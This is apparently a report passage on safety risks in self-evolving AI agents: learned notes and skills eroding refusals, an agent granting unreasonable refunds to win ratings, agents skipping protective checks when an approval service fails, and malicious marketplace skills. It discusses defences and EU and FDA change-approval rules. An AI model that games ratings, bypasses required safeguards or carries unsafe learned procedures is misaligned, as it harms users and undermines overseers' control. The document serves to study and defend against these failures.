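In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it learned. It had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs, but refused 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply by round 60.

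The most troubling case for someone who reviews procedures by reading them is a workflow that an optimiser developed for programming tasks. The final version had the model write three solutions independently, then selected one. It looked harmless, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to pick the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could also be the most harmful. Adding an instruction to consider safety raised the share of safe responses only to 13.1%.

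*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had learned only from harmless tasks. All seven models tested became more likely to carry out harmful requests. On one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the stored notes with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed close to their original levels, so the increase came from the content of the notes rather than the longer context.

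The notes described how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. Agents became less safe as they retrieved more notes, and the effect didn't fade with time. Adding records of refusals helped, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests. A reviewer could therefore be right to approve each note individually while the library as a whole made the agent less safe. The office should run safety tests on each new procedure and on the agent with the full library loaded.

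Harmful instructions can also outlast the task they were given for. Suppose a colleague once asks the agent to copy the weekly report to a private address, and the reviser saves this as normal practice. Months later, another colleague asks only for the report, and the agent sends a copy to that address. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested for this by alternating malicious and harmless tasks, erasing everything except the skill library, and then assigning three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method they tried saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final tasks. Every agent ran on the same language model, so the rates may not hold for other models.

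Learning raised success on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a gate that measured only success would often have accepted the learned skills. Mao and colleagues therefore added a check when the agent saves a skill and another when it uses one. A model looks for unsafe passages, and a second step can delete or narrow them but can't add text. The system also keeps each skill's history and retires skills after harmful results.

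| Version tested on one agent | Harm in the final tasks | Harmless work completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Full protection | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Full protection, with tests that repaired skills still work | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Same controls, but judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |

Much of the benefit may come simply from pruning the library, since the version that judged only usefulness also cut harm by more than half. Each row covers 150 tasks, so the gap between 4.0% and 5.3% is two tasks.

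### When recovery skips a check

A safeguard can also disappear during a single run. If the approval system goes down, an agent trying to finish its task may find another way to send the report. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 tasks that required a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it. When the researchers made the protective service fail, agents went on to act without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when failures were placed at random. In 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, the agent still completed the task.

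Agents also acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs in which nothing had failed. In a follow-up, some continued even after receiving a valid message that the protection was not in place.

Such runs can mislead a reviser that learns from success. If the agent skips an unavailable approval and the partner accepts the file, the trace shows a quick, successful run. The reviser could then turn this workaround into a new procedure, which would be revision B.

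Ma and colleagues prevent this with software that stores the requirements outside the agent's plan and checks them immediately before each sensitive action. The requirements still apply if the agent chooses another route. Evidence applies only to a specific version of a file, so a file that changes after a scan must be scanned again. Protection was never lost in 576 runs with this software, compared with 97 losses in the runs without it. Since every sensitive action must pass the check, there should be no losses, so the result mainly confirms that the check worked for the actions it covered.

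Some work was left unfinished when the software only blocked unsafe actions, and DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 tasks safely. When the software also suggested permitted alternatives, all 35 of the model's completed runs ended safely. The office's mail server could likewise refuse an unapproved report and list the deputy as a possible approver.

### Skill files from strangers

Downloading a skill file in effect lets an unknown author edit the system's procedures. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace and stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and saved browser logins. Their review discusses governing skills by level of trust, running them in isolation and recording where they came from. In the office, a person should have to approve a downloaded skill before it can run anywhere with access to real data or the mail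 system.

The agent itself is a poor judge of such files. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in public software projects and gave the projects to agents. The best of six models refused to turn them into tools only 7.28% of the time. Telling the model to assess safety first raised this to 69.0%, which would still let through nearly a third of the projects.

### Does readable text make behaviour inspectable?

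Advocates of explicit procedures argue that organisations can govern agents only if the agents follow rules that people can examine. Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Agentic Business Process Management*, a manifesto by researchers who study business processes and agents. They want an agent to make its own decisions within an explicit frame of goals and constraints, and to be able to explain its actions, respond to people in conversation and modify itself. They put the frame first and self-modification last, and they treat explanations as a prerequisite for deployment. They also call for experiments to test the programme's assumptions.

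Sceptics reply that the text leaves the decisive choices to the model. The new step 2 can be "remove any column that contains personal data", but whether the model treats a job title as personal data depends on its weights. Models also skip many of the steps they read. The harmless-looking workflow that weakened refusals is strong evidence for the sceptics, since a careful reader would probably have approved it.

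They also argue that tidy text creates false confidence. In the SkillLens study, people became much more confident on slightly better evidence, which fits this worry. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, an AI judge rated how legitimate unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and the average rating was often about 4 out of 5.

These objections are strongest where a model interprets the procedure and weaker where conventional software enforces it. A mail server that requires an approval, for example, will block an unapproved file whatever the model outputs. The sceptics' argument therefore supports enforcing the approval step in software, and testing the model's judgement about personal data on many columns instead of trusting the procedure's wording. It doesn't support moving the procedure into the model's weights, because the model would still make the same judgements and the office would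 lose the text it can check and correct.

A written procedure exists before the run, so people can approve it and other software can enforce it. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work through a task. Nobody approves this chain of thought in advance, and it may not reflect what determined the model's action. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. If the agent's chain of thought becomes less informative, the office can still read its procedures, but it has one less way to find out why the agent departed from them.

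### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face a similar problem when they approve a system that will later change. A self-revising system would be impractical if every edit required a new approval, but without any further approvals the original one would soon mean little. The EU and the United States both let developers get certain kinds of change approved in advance.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to check that they meet the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either an unplanned change that affects whether it meets those requirements or a change to the purpose for which it was assessed. Under an exception in Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use isn't substantial if the provider determined the change at the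 time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's introductory text describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, which seems broad enough to include an agent that rewrites its procedures.

Providers don't have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

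In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI software two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission.

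The weekly report would fall under neither law, but the office could write a similar plan. The plan might let the reviser add names to the list of columns to remove if each new version passes tests on held-out tables. That would have covered adding "contact", but not revision A, which replaces the list with a judgement about personal data. Such plans therefore suit routine changes better than the unexpected repairs that make language models attractive as revisers.

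Revision B would be hard to include in such a plan. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. If the system relied on an approval step for that oversight, deleting the step would probably count as a substantial modification.
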